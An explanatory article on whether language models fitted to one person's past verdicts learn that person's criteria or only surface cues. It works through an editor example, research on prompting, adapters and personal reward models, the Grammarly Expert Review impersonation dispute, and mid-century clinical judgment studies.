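# Does a Model Trained on One Person's Judgments Learn Their Reasons or Their Surface Style?

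## What can a model pick up from one person's judgments?

A personal model is a language model fitted to one person to predict that person's decisions. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives, including by answering questions. Researchers and companies have fitted personal models to survey respondents, to scientists choosing between research ideas, and to editors. They usually start from a record of the person's verdicts. A verdict is one recorded decision, such as accepting a text, preferring A to B, or giving a rating.

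A personal model that correctly predicts someone's next verdict may have learned what that person looks for, what nearly everyone looks for, or a coincidental pattern in the earlier cases. A single correct prediction is not enough to tell which.

Suppose the editor of a popular science magazine has read 100 submissions, accepted 40, rejected 60, and sent each author a short note. The publisher wants a model that predicts the editor's decision on submission 101.

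### From old decisions to a prediction

The cheapest method is prompting. The publisher pastes some or all of the old submissions into the model's input with the editor's decision beside each, adds the new submission, and asks what the editor would decide. The examples are part of the text the model continues, and they don't change the model itself.

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable it makes each possible continuation of a text. A training program gives the model an old submission, checks how much probability it assigns to the editor's real decision, and shifts the weights slightly to make that decision more probable. The program goes through the whole set of submissions this way, often several times.

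A reward model produces a score instead of text. To train one on this editor's decisions, the publisher could pair every accepted submission with every rejected one and adjust the model's weights until the accepted text tends to score higher. The training formula turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. Forty acceptances and sixty rejections yield 2,400 pairs, but these come from only 100 decisions. After training, the publisher picks a cut-off and predicts acceptance for any submission that scores above it.

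With any of these methods, the test has to use held-out cases, which are decisions the publisher kept out of the prompt and the training. A large model can memorise a hundred decisions, so repeating them would prove nothing. The publisher might therefore use 80 and keep back 20. If the model gets 15 of the 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 53 to 89 per cent, and a rule that always answers "reject" would get about 12 right. More cases would narrow that range, but the 20 would still come from the same set of decisions as the 80, so any accidental pattern in that set would affect both.

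### Four routes to the same answer

Submission 101 is a 4,000-word essay on sleep. It digresses, gets two dates wrong, and omits the studies that contradict its thesis. The editor rejects it, as the model predicted. What could the model have picked up that led it to predict the rejection?

The model may pick up shared opinion, the part of the editor's verdicts that most other people would also give. Almost any editor would reject a wandering essay with wrong dates. A language model learns much of this in its general training and might have predicted the rejection without seeing any of the hundred decisions. This editor really does dislike wrong dates, but a model that has learned only shared opinion would predict the verdicts of another magazine's editor equally well.

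The model may instead have learned to predict the verdicts from length. Suppose most of the rejected submissions ran past 3,000 words, because the magazine tells its regular contributors to stay under 1,500 and strangers do not know about the limit. The editor cuts freely and does not mind length. Length is then a surface cue, which is a feature that correlates with the verdicts in the data but could be changed on its own without changing the editor's verdict. Topic can also be a surface cue. If the hundred submissions included six essays on diet, all badly argued, the model may learn to predict rejection for anything about diet.

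A model can also pick up the editor's way of phrasing verdicts. Most of the editor's notes to authors open with "Not for us, I'm afraid", and a model that imitates them will open most of its own notes the same way. Because this editor rejects more than half of submissions, the phrase will often give the right verdict, whatever the submission contains. The wording is personal, and a colleague might recognise it at once, which makes it easy to overrate. Anyone who scores the model by how closely its notes resemble the real ones will give it credit for the phrase alone.

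The model may instead have learned the editor's criteria, meaning which properties of a case the verdicts depend on, how much each one matters, and when it applies. This editor wants authors to face the best evidence against their own thesis. That matters a lot in an argumentative essay and not at all in a profile of a scientist. Clumsy prose seldom matters more, because the editor can fix it.

Two more submissions make it possible to tell the four apart. The editor rejects number 102, which is short and polished but leaves out the contrary evidence, and accepts number 103, which is short and clumsy but devotes a third of its length to the best objection.

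| What the model learned | 101: long, muddled, skips the contrary evidence | 102: short, polished, skips the contrary evidence | 103: short, clumsy, faces the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | reject | accept | reject |
| Length, a surface cue | reject | accept | accept |
| The stock phrase | reject | reject | reject |
| The editor's criteria | reject | reject | accept |
| *The editor's real verdict* | *reject* | *reject* | *accept* |

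A model that looked only at length, or only at the stock phrase, would get two out of three cases right here without any grasp of what the editor values. A real model will probably mix all four, in proportions that nobody knows. Careful authors tend to be careful about everything, so an ordinary pile of submissions may hold many cases like 101 and few like 102 or 103. This is one reason verdicts alone may not reveal the criteria behind them.

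The reasons an editor states in notes may not match the criteria behind the verdicts. The editor might tell the writer of 101 that the piece was too long, either to be kind or from a sincere but mistaken belief that length decided the verdict. A model that learned from such notes could give the editor's usual explanation fluently and still reject long essays that the editor would have accepted.

### When style is one of the criteria

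Whether a stylistic feature is a surface cue or a criterion depends on the person. It is a criterion if changing it alone would change the person's verdict. An editor, for example, may care about short sentences for their own sake, and a model that favours short sentences has then learned something true about that editor. Sentence length, tone and format therefore can't be treated as surface features for everyone, with only argument and evidence counted as reasons.

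The publisher could run this test on essays the editor has not read. Someone writes a second version of each essay, joining the short sentences into long ones without changing the facts, the order or the argument. The editor then judges one version of each essay, chosen at random. If the editor accepts clearly fewer of the long-sentence versions, sentence length is among the editor's criteria. If a large trial shows no difference, sentence length is a surface cue, however well it predicted the first hundred decisions. The publisher can also run both versions through the model. If the model's predictions change with sentence length but the editor's decisions do not, the model has learned the surface cue.

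It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. Joining sentences, for example, adds conjunctions and can blur an argument, so an editor who rejects the new version may be reacting to the lost clarity. A criterion that carries little weight changes the decision only on borderline submissions, so a handful of pairs could miss it. The result may also hold for news items but not for essays.

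### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly's Expert Review feature shows what happens when a company skips such tests and also lacks the verdicts. In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant whose parent company is now called Superhuman, began giving paying users AI-written advice on their drafts under the names of real writers, scholars and editors, apparently without asking any of them. One was Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist and a contributing editor at the New York Times. Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) says users first saw that the tool was "finding experts to review your piece", then that it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments such as "Sharpen the opening" appeared under her name beside particular passages. A click opened a longer suggestion "inspired by" her, and a button pasted an example of the rewrite into the draft.

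In The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told Nilay Patel, one of the impersonated editors, that the names and advice in Expert Review came "right from the popular LLMs" (large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude). Mehrotra compared the feature to asking a chatbot which people would be the most useful reviewers of a text and having it draw on their most interesting works. By that account, Expert Review worked by prompting, and its raw material was what the experts had published, with no record of what they had cut, queried or turned down in other people's drafts. The magazine publisher would be in the same position with only the editor's own essays instead of the hundred decisions.

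The people named in the advice thought it was poor. Angwin (2026) reported in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* that some of it was bland, but one suggestion was to open a news article about hospital websites with an invented patient called Laura. For a reporter that is fabrication, and no plausible reading of Angwin's criteria would permit it. She also objected that the edits under her name were "making the sentences worse, more complex", according to Legal Reader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). Patel read out a tip given under his name, to add emotional words to a headline, and told Mehrotra that he had never said anything like it in more than 15 years of editing.

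The technology journalist Casey Newton came closest to a comparison. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, he describes running Expert Review on a colleague's first draft about a protest at OpenAI, which he had edited himself. Newton had asked for a tighter opening and less exposition, and had questioned whether one protest could carry a story about the wider backlash against AI. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, the tool suggested opening with sensory imagery, such as a chant echoing off glass towers, and cited the vivid detail in his book *Bad Blood*. Even if Carreyrou does write that way, he would not necessarily ask for the same in a colleague's report of a protest. Advice under the name of Kara Swisher, another journalist, called for a digression. Newton, who has often had suggestions from the real Swisher,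 found it nothing like hers.

In another trial, described in *grammarly generated fake expert reviews by real scholars*, Rettberg (2026) generated an essay on Black game studies and showed the resulting review to Kishonna Gray, a scholar named in it. The advice under Gray's name was to give a more precise date. The stated reason was that Gray's work is situated, tying the experience of Black players to what is happening around them at the time. Rettberg thought the advice harmless and the explanation reasonable as a description of Gray, but adding "In the early 2000s" to a sentence does very little to situate it.

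Most of these examples, such as advice to sharpen the opening, add detail or be precise, look like shared opinion with a name attached. The evidence is informal, though. The critics knew that a machine had written the advice, several had good reason to be angry, and they naturally published the worst cases. Newton compared comments on only one draft, and his own persona never appeared because users could not choose their reviewer. A proper test would collect the tool's comments under Angwin's name on drafts she had really edited, then count how many of her changes those comments matched. It would repeat the count with comments from the same language model under no name. Neither Superhuman nor any of these critics appears to have published such a test.

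Superhuman defended the feature's labelling more than its accuracy. Mehrotra told The Verge that each suggestion credited a specific work and linked to it, which he regarded as ordinary attribution and far from impersonation. But Bonifield (2026), in *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga*, found that the links were often broken or led to unrelated articles, and that the articles contained no editing advice. Mehrotra hardly defended the feature's quality, calling it bad for users and experts alike. He agreed with Patel that an editor's approach is very hard to recover from finished work. He said that doing it well would require the editor to sit down and show how they would edit, which amounts to asking for their verdicts.

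Angwin sued Superhuman in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026, alleging that it had used people's names for profit without their consent, in breach of New York and California law. Superhuman had announced earlier that day that it was withdrawing the feature, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). The company says the claims are without merit.

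The same article describes a more cautious design. The philosopher John Kaag spent 30 hours recording commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, whose chatbot repeats his words verbatim as users read the book. This keeps invented opinions out of the quoted passages, but it works only where Kaag has already said something relevant. Users of Expert Review brought drafts that Angwin and the others had never read, and people who consult a personal model usually want a judgment on something new too. The magazine's publisher can look up what the editor decided about the first hundred submissions. A model that judges by length will also do well on the next few, until the magazine posts its word limit on its website and strangers start sending short essays. Shared opinion would still help after that change, but any general language model can supply it. A model of this particular editor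 is useful to the publisher only if it is right about submissions the editor has not seen, including those that differ from the first hundred.

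## How is a model fitted to one person?

The publisher can use several methods to turn the editor's hundred decisions into a personal model. These methods need different amounts of data. They also differ in what the model stores about the editor, which limits what it can learn. It may store the decisions themselves, a paragraph of description, a few million numbers, or as few as eight numbers.

### Past verdicts in the prompt

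Prompting works with even a handful of decisions. The prompt contains the old cases word for word, so the model can use everything they reveal about the editor's criteria. If the record is too long for the prompt, a search program adds only the old cases most similar to the new one. But the model may still use the texts and ignore the verdicts.

In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to predict which of two responses a simulated user would prefer, with that user's past comparisons in the prompt. They then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" on the past comparisons and left the texts unchanged. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite taste, yet on average 86 per cent of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

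On one dataset, including the user's history raised a model's accuracy on the training cases from 48 to 97 per cent, but the same model reached only 53 per cent on new cases, where guessing gives 50. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked before.

Larger models have failed in a similar way. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024, ten comparisons by a simulated user with unusual tastes. Both models then predicted that user's next choice at about chance level. For a user who always chose the more helpful response, Gemini scored 63 per cent with no examples and 62 per cent with ten. It seems to have ignored the examples and applied its own idea of a good answer, which reflects shared opinion. Today's models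 may do better. Retrieving relevant parts of a user's history doesn't remove the difficulty either. In the benchmark *PersonaFeedback* (2025), models with retrieved history mostly did about as well as models with no personal information.

### A written profile

The publisher can also have a language model summarise the editor first. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The model writes out possible reasons for a person's past choices and condenses them into a short persona. The method then selects the most informative past choices and adds them to the prompt with the persona.

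A good profile of the editor might read: "The editor wants an essay to answer the best objection to its thesis, forgives clumsy prose, and applies neither rule strictly to profiles of scientists." It would state the editor's criteria, with rough weights and conditions, and the editor could read and correct it. But the same decisions might also support "dislikes long submissions from newcomers", and a language model can write a plausible case for either. A summary also leaves things out. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a method that replaced the history with a learned summary scored 52 per cent on the dataset where using the full history scored 53.

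### A small set of extra weights

Fine-tuning a whole language model for each person would mean storing billions of numbers per person. A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. For one such matrix W, the adapted version is

W′ = W + s · M · N

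where s is a fixed scaling number and M and N are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, M might have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and N 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers where W has almost 17 million. The training data are the person's past cases with the verdict for each.

An adapter could store a criterion and the conditions under which it applies, but it could just as well store a coincidence, because it has far more adjustable numbers than the editor has decisions. Nobody can tell which it has stored by inspecting those numbers. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined a set-up in which each person's adapter had 4.19 million numbers.

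Much of what an adapter learns from one person is shared with other people. Sui and colleagues compared adapters trained separately for different users. They found 32 directions of change, out of a possible 4,096, that were common in one group of users, and these accounted for 54 to 68 per cent of the change in other people's adapters. Random directions accounted for less than 1 per cent. The researchers' system, LINEUP, therefore learns a bank of adjustments from many people. For a new person, it uses that person's history to select from the bank and trains only eight numbers.

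One of the tests was to predict the star rating a person gave a product from the text of their review. Llama 2, an older open model, was off by 1.34 stars on average before any training. Training on other people's reviews cut the error to 0.22. Adding retrieved history brought it to 0.216, a private adapter to 0.18 and LINEUP to 0.15. Nearly all of the improvement came from learning the task, which the model could do from any user's data.

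Wang and colleagues also store the history in the weights, but more directly. For each past comparison, their method subtracts the model's internal representation of the rejected text from that of the chosen text, and uses the difference to adjust a weight matrix. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every adjustment. When they repeated the label-swapping test with this method, 78 per cent of the correct predictions changed. On the dataset where prompting had reached 53 per cent accuracy, the method reached 75 per cent. The method makes the model use the verdicts, but it doesn't separate criteria from surface cues. If the editor's accepted texts happen to be shorter, the difference includes shortness, and the model stores that too.

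### A reward model for one person

A reward model learns from comparisons, usually through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the model gives to texts A and B. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so a gap of 0 between the scores gives 0.5 and a large positive gap gives a value close to 1. Training adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities.

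If every comparison comes from the editor, r is a personal score. It can be any function that a language model can compute, including one with conditions and exceptions, so fitting it takes a lot of data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models typically need thousands of comparisons. With fewer, many scoring functions fit the data equally well, including some that depend on length or topic.

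Pooling many people's comparisons provides enough data but obscures individual preferences. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer the other. A single shared score that always ranks the majority's answer higher is wrong for the same 49 per cent every time.

### Shared features with personal weights

A middle course is to learn from many people which features of a text can matter, and from one person only how much each feature matters. The formula becomes

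P(person u prefers A to B) = σ(wᵤ · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

φ(A), read "phi of A", is a list of numbers describing text A, one for each feature, and φ(B) does the same for B. The lists are the same whoever is judging. wᵤ is a list of person u's weights, one per feature, with a negative weight for a feature that u dislikes. The dot means that each weight multiplies the difference on its own feature and the results are added up. σ is the same function as before.

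Suppose there are two features, sourcing and length, and A scores 1 unit higher than B on sourcing and 1 unit lower on length. Then φ(A) − φ(B) = (1, −1). For a person with weights (2.0, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2.0 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5, so the probability of choosing A is σ(1.5) = 0.82. Someone with weights (0.5, 2.0) prefers longer texts and cares more about length than sourcing. Their weighted sum is −1.5, and the probability of choosing A falls to 0.18.

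Barreto and colleagues call their model a reward-feature model. Each training comparison carries an anonymous label for the rater who made it, and training adjusts the features and all the raters' weights together. For a new person, the features stay fixed and the program fits only that person's weights. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical problem that is manageable with few examples. Learning features that work for new people takes many raters. In their analysis, extra verdicts from the same raters cannot remove all the error, and the best use of a fixed budget is to collect one verdict each from as many people as possible.

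The users were simulated so that the right answers would be known. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the question. The reward-feature model was trained on 60 of these users, without being given the features, and then tested on 500 new ones. A shared reward model, which makes the same predictions for every user, predicted the new users' choices with 62.6 per cent accuracy. The reward-feature model was less accurate than that after five comparisons per user, at 59 per cent, but reached 70.5 per cent after ten, about 77 per cent after 30 and 79 per cent after 90.

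Even the number of adverbs was a criterion here, because the simulated verdicts depended on it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn criteria from a few dozen verdicts, at least when the criteria combine in the simple weighted sum that the method assumes. A second test used existing reward models in place of people, and the reward-feature model matched or beat the shared one in most cases. Those existing models had learned from pooled human judgments, so each was more like a group of people than like one person.

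Shenfeld and colleagues use the same formula in a method called PReF. They arrange the training data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, approximates the table as the product of two much smaller ones, one containing people's weights and the other the features of the pairs. Further training refines both. To fit the model to a new person, they repeatedly ask about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked better than 40 random ones. A separate reward model for each person needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well.

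The researchers then tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, volunteers chose between an answer from GPT-4o and a version of that answer adapted to them. They preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). This is better evidence than simulation, but no volunteer judged answers adapted to someone else, so some of the advantage could come from changes that most people would have liked.

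PReF also did better than people's own instructions in a test on PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot answers and wrote down how they wanted a chatbot to behave. Language models playing the participants judged the answers. Answers that followed the written instructions beat generic ones 62 per cent of the time. PReF's answers did so 77 per cent of the time after five comparisons and 80 per cent after ten.

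The fitted weights can't be read as a list of the person's criteria without further evidence, because different features and weights can give identical predictions. In the example above, we could replace sourcing and length with "sourcing plus length" and "sourcing minus length". The difference between A and B would become (0, 2), and the first person's weights would become (1.25, 0.75). The sum would still be 1.5, and every other prediction would stay the same, but reading the weights as criteria would now mean that the person cares about two odd mixtures of sourcing and length.

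### When a feature is missing

If φ has no feature for what the person cares about, neither different weights nor more verdicts from the person can make up for it. Two texts that differ only in that respect have the same φ, so the difference is zero and the formula gives σ(0) = 0.5 for everyone.

Barreto and colleagues fitted personal weights to the 1,024 internal features of the shared reward model, which had learned from pooled verdicts without distinguishing between raters. After ten comparisons per user, accuracy was 62.9 per cent, practically the same as with no personal weights. Accuracy was 70.5 per cent when they used only 32 features learned from verdicts labelled by rater. Pooled training apparently kept too little information about what people disagreed on.

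A missing criterion does more damage when it correlates with a feature that φ includes. Suppose φ includes length and polish but not whether an author addresses contrary evidence. If the authors who address it also tend to write short, polished pieces, fitting will give the editor a negative weight on length and a positive one on polish. The model will then rank submission 102, which is polished, above submission 103, which addresses the evidence, even though the editor chose 103. More submissions with the same correlation would only reduce the model's uncertainty about the wrong weights.

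The same problem arises when a reason applies only under certain conditions. This editor demands contrary evidence in essays but not in profiles, and a weighted sum can express that only if φ contains a feature for "faces contrary evidence, in an essay". Each such combination needs its own feature, and each feature adds another weight to estimate. With 40 answers per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six features. The features also depend on who supplied the training verdicts. In the volunteer study, they were learned from simulated users with set preferences on attributes such as length, and GPT-4's names for them included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". A model built on these features could learn how formal the editor likes a text to be, but probably not what the editor thinks of its argument.

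### Writing a rubric before scoring

A model that writes its criteria in words can use criteria outside a fixed list. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write an evaluation before scoring. The model first uses the person's past choices and the new question to describe what this person is likely to want in this situation. It then turns the description into a rubric with weighted criteria, scores each response on the rubric and adds up the results. Because it writes a new rubric for each question, it can give more weight to brevity in one setting and to depth in another.

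Training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for picking the response the person had chosen and, with half the weight, for covering preferences that the person had stated or the researchers had generated. The last stage added more and more hard cases and rewarded only the correct choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on choices by real users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers, and by PRISM participants. Both sets of choices came from users whose choices looked especially open to personalisation. The table gives the accuracy of methods built on the same language model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

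| Method | What it has about the person | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | nothing | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Past verdicts in the prompt | the verdicts | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| SynthesizeMe profile in the prompt | a persona and selected verdicts | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Shared reward model | nothing | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe profile | a persona and selected verdicts | 69.8% | 62.8% |
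| P-GenRM | past verdicts, from which it writes a persona and rubric | 72.7% | 65.3% |

The standard errors are about 2 points for Chatbot Arena and under 1 for PRISM. The shared reward model, which is given no information about the individual, scores higher than both ways of prompting with personal data. P-GenRM improves on the shared model by 5.5 points in one test and 2 in the other. Some of that gain may come from reasoning before scoring, which could help with anyone's choices.

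Some evidence suggests that the personal data matter. P-GenRM can also score responses using the histories of similar users. With eight of these histories and without the person's own, it reached 66.9 per cent on Chatbot Arena and 57.7 per cent on PRISM, well below its results with the person's own history. It did best, at 75.9 and 68.1 per cent, when it averaged 16 evaluations from the person's history with eight from similar users.

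The model may pick the right response even if its rubric doesn't contain the person's criteria. In a version without the last training stage, removing the reward for covering stated preferences lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on each dataset, so the model can evidently choose correctly without much help from that reward. It might favour the longer answer and then write a rubric that gives depth a lot of weight. The editor could still read the rubric and object to it, which nobody can do with an adapter.

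### From separate scores to one verdict

A rubric also needs a rule for combining its scores, and a weighted sum is only one option. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) studies how evaluators combine scores on separate criteria into an overall score. It cites a study of how people would prioritise patients for kidney transplants, in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a weighted sum.

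Kitch and Shah prove that fitting a weighted sum to such a rule can give the wrong answer about which criterion matters more. Suppose an editor accepts a piece only if it is well sourced and also addresses contrary evidence, and the two criteria count equally. Of 32 submissions, 10 meet both criteria, 10 are only well sourced, 2 only address contrary evidence, and 10 meet neither. The best-fitting weighted sum, by ordinary least squares with a constant term, gives sourcing a weight of 0.25 and contrary evidence a weight of 0.75. The editor seems to care three times as much about contrary evidence as about sourcing, only because of the mix of submissions.

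Their alternative assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Among the rules that meet this condition, the method looks for one that fits the data, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum. It sets the size of the penalty by checking predictions on held-out data. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the method removed up to 69 per cent of the avoidable error that a weighted sum left, although the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings.

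The method fits one rule to a whole community. Kitch and Shah applied it to reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where reviewers score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution and then give an overall rating. Contribution was by far the best predictor of the rating. They also measured the gap between each reviewer's rating and the rating the common rule would give for the same three scores. Under a simplified model of how the conference decides, removing these gaps would change nearly 16 per cent of the decisions. A gap may mean that the reviewer weighs the criteria differently from other reviewers, or that the reviewer was inconsistent that day.

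People also differ in how they score each criterion. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts differed widely in how strictly they scored the same dimension, especially market size and whether a need was real. A 3 from one expert may be a 4 from another, so a model of one person has to learn that person's scale as well as the rule for combining the scores. Three criteria with four possible scores each, as at ICLR, allow 64 combinations, and Tripadvisor's six ratings of one to five stars allow 15,625. Kitch and Shah had at least 197,000 reviews for each of their Tripadvisor analyses, but the publisher has a hundred decisions, and the editor never scored the criteria separately.

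## Can verdicts alone reveal the reasons behind them?

Verdicts can show which criterion an editor uses only in cases where rival criteria lead to different verdicts, and an ordinary record may hold very few of those. Suppose a simpler editor than the one discussed so far accepts every well-sourced submission and rejects all the others. At this editor's magazine, the well-sourced pieces are mostly the long ones, because writers who have done the research usually need more room to report it. The hundred submissions divide as follows.

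| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Well sourced, so accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Badly sourced, so rejected | 2 | 47 |

The rule "accept if well sourced" fits all 100 verdicts, and "accept if long" fits 95. A model that learned the length rule will also score about 95 per cent on new submissions of the same kind, because its accuracy equals the share of cases in which length and sourcing go together. If the magazine then receives more short, well-sourced news items and more long, unsourced opinion pieces, until length and sourcing go together only half the time, that model's score falls to 50 per cent, while a model that learned the sourcing rule still scores 100 per cent.

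### Which cases carry the information

The two rules predict the same verdict in 95 of the 100 cases, so those verdicts cannot favour either rule. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, quantifies this. Suppose the editor errs on one submission in ten, whichever rule is the true one. Acceptance of a long, well-sourced piece then has a probability of 0.9 under both rules, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Acceptance of a short, well-sourced piece has a probability of 0.9 under the sourcing rule and 0.1 under the length rule, so it multiplies the odds in favour of sourcing by nine. Rejection of a long, badly sourced piece does the same. Five such verdicts multiply the odds by 9⁵, about 59,000. If every long piece had been well sourced and every short piece badly sourced, no number of verdicts would have changed the odds.

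Held-out cases from the same pile don't solve this. If the publisher draws 20 of the 100 submissions at random for testing, on average, the two rules will disagree on one of them. About 32 per cent of the time they will disagree on none, and the length model will score 20 out of 20.

Five counterexamples may not be enough to steer training away from length, because a program can count words without error but will often misjudge whether a piece is well sourced. Suppose the model recognises good sourcing correctly 90 per cent of the time. A rule based on what it recognises then fits about 90 verdicts in 100, while a rule based on length still fits 95. Where the two signals conflict, length is right about twice as often (0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 of all cases, against 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045). Relying on length is therefore the best this model can do at predicting more verdicts of the same kind, and training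 that rewards correct predictions pushes it to do so.

Discordant cases also help decide between only two explanations at a time. The five here can show that sourcing explains the verdicts better than length does. But they can't rule out "accept academics" as the rule if all 51 accepted authors happened to have a university post and none of the rejected ones did. Someone has to think of that explanation before anyone can look for cases that would test it.

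### Formulas for clinicians

Psychologists faced this problem in the mid-twentieth century, when they began to model how clinicians diagnose patients. Many of them used the lens model, which treats a judgment as an estimate of something the judge can't observe directly, such as an illness, from visible cues, such as test scores. One set of weights describes how the cues relate to the truth, and another describes how they relate to the judge's estimates. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) presents the model as a way to break a doctor's or teacher's accuracy into components. Policy capturing estimates only the second set of weights. A researcher collects someone's judgments on many cases, fits a weighted sum of the cues to them, and calls the fitted weights that person's policy.

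These formulas often fitted judges' ratings very well. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960), two people rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information about each, then rated them again several days later. A weighted sum correlated at 0.95 with one judge's ratings and at 0.83 with the other's. The first judge's two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.88, so 0.95 was about as high as any prediction of that judge's ratings could go.

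Hoffman argued that even a perfect fit would not show how a judge thinks. If the formula X + Y predicts someone's judgments, then so does √(X² + Y² + 2XY), which gives the same number whenever the sum is positive. The judge may be doing either calculation, or neither. Hoffman called such a formula a "paramorphic representation" because it reproduces the judgments without showing the process behind them. The term comes from mineralogy. Chemical analysis can't distinguish calcite from aragonite, since both are calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, and mineralogists call one a paramorph of the other. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) explains the term by saying that a weighted average can simulate judges who never compute one.

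Hoffman did not find this troubling, and his own example gives no reason to. The two expressions agree on every possible case, so the publisher would never notice which one a model used. Length and sourcing, however, disagree on 5 cases in 100. To be right about future submissions, a personal model must base its predictions on the same properties of a submission that the editor's verdicts depend on, but it doesn't have to go through the editor's mental steps.

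Hoffman also considered that more practical worry. Suppose a judge rates people's intelligence from their school marks and ignores their father's IQ, which is on the same sheet and correlates closely with the marks. The formula might still give the father's IQ some weight. Hoffman worked through the extreme case, in which the father's IQ is related to the judgments only through the marks, and showed that its weight is zero. The same is true of the editor's figures. Length correlates at 0.90 with acceptance, yet a regression on both features gives sourcing all the weight and length none. If the analyst leaves sourcing out, length gets a weight of 0.90.

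Hoffman's reassurance therefore holds only if the formula includes an accurate measure of the cue the judge used, and if that cue sometimes differs from the one that merely accompanies it. Hoffman could arrange most of this because his judges saw only a short list of numbers. An essay can have any number of features, and nobody has listed them for the editor's hundred submissions.

Two quite different formulas can also fit a real judge's ratings. One psychologist, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores, described looking for patterns in which some scores mattered only in pairs and others only when they were extreme. Hoffman describes a formula built to match that account, and it correlated at 0.88 with the ratings. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated at 0.91.

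### Goldberg's clinicians

The best-known study of this kind, Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), tested whether the formula could outperform the person. It used the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile gave the patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire. All the patients had a clear diagnosis, psychosis in roughly half the cases and neurosis in the rest. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared how well the clinician and the formula predicted the diagnosis.

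On average, the clinicians' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' ratings at 0.31. The formula did better than the clinician it came from in 86 per cent of pairs. When each formula was fitted to only a tenth of the profiles and compared with its clinician on the rest, the formula still did better in 72 per cent of pairs.

The lens model equation shows where the difference came from:

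accuracy = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how closely a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how closely one can predict the clinician's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained in the diagnosis and in the ratings. For the typical clinician, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ 0.77, G 0.68 and C 0.08. The first term is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05, which add up to roughly the 0.28. A formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, so its Rₛ is 1, the second term vanishes, and its accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The formula was more accurate because removing the inconsistency caused by clinicians' tiredness, boredom and distraction helped more than losing whatever they saw beyond a weighted sum hurt.

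The positive C means that the clinicians were picking up something valid that the formulas missed, so the formulas had not fully captured their reasoning. Ganzach later reanalyzed the same ratings in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* and found that a formula fitted them better when it also included how widely the scores within a profile were scattered. The weighted sum had predicted the clinicians' ratings well even though it left out something those ratings seem to have depended on.

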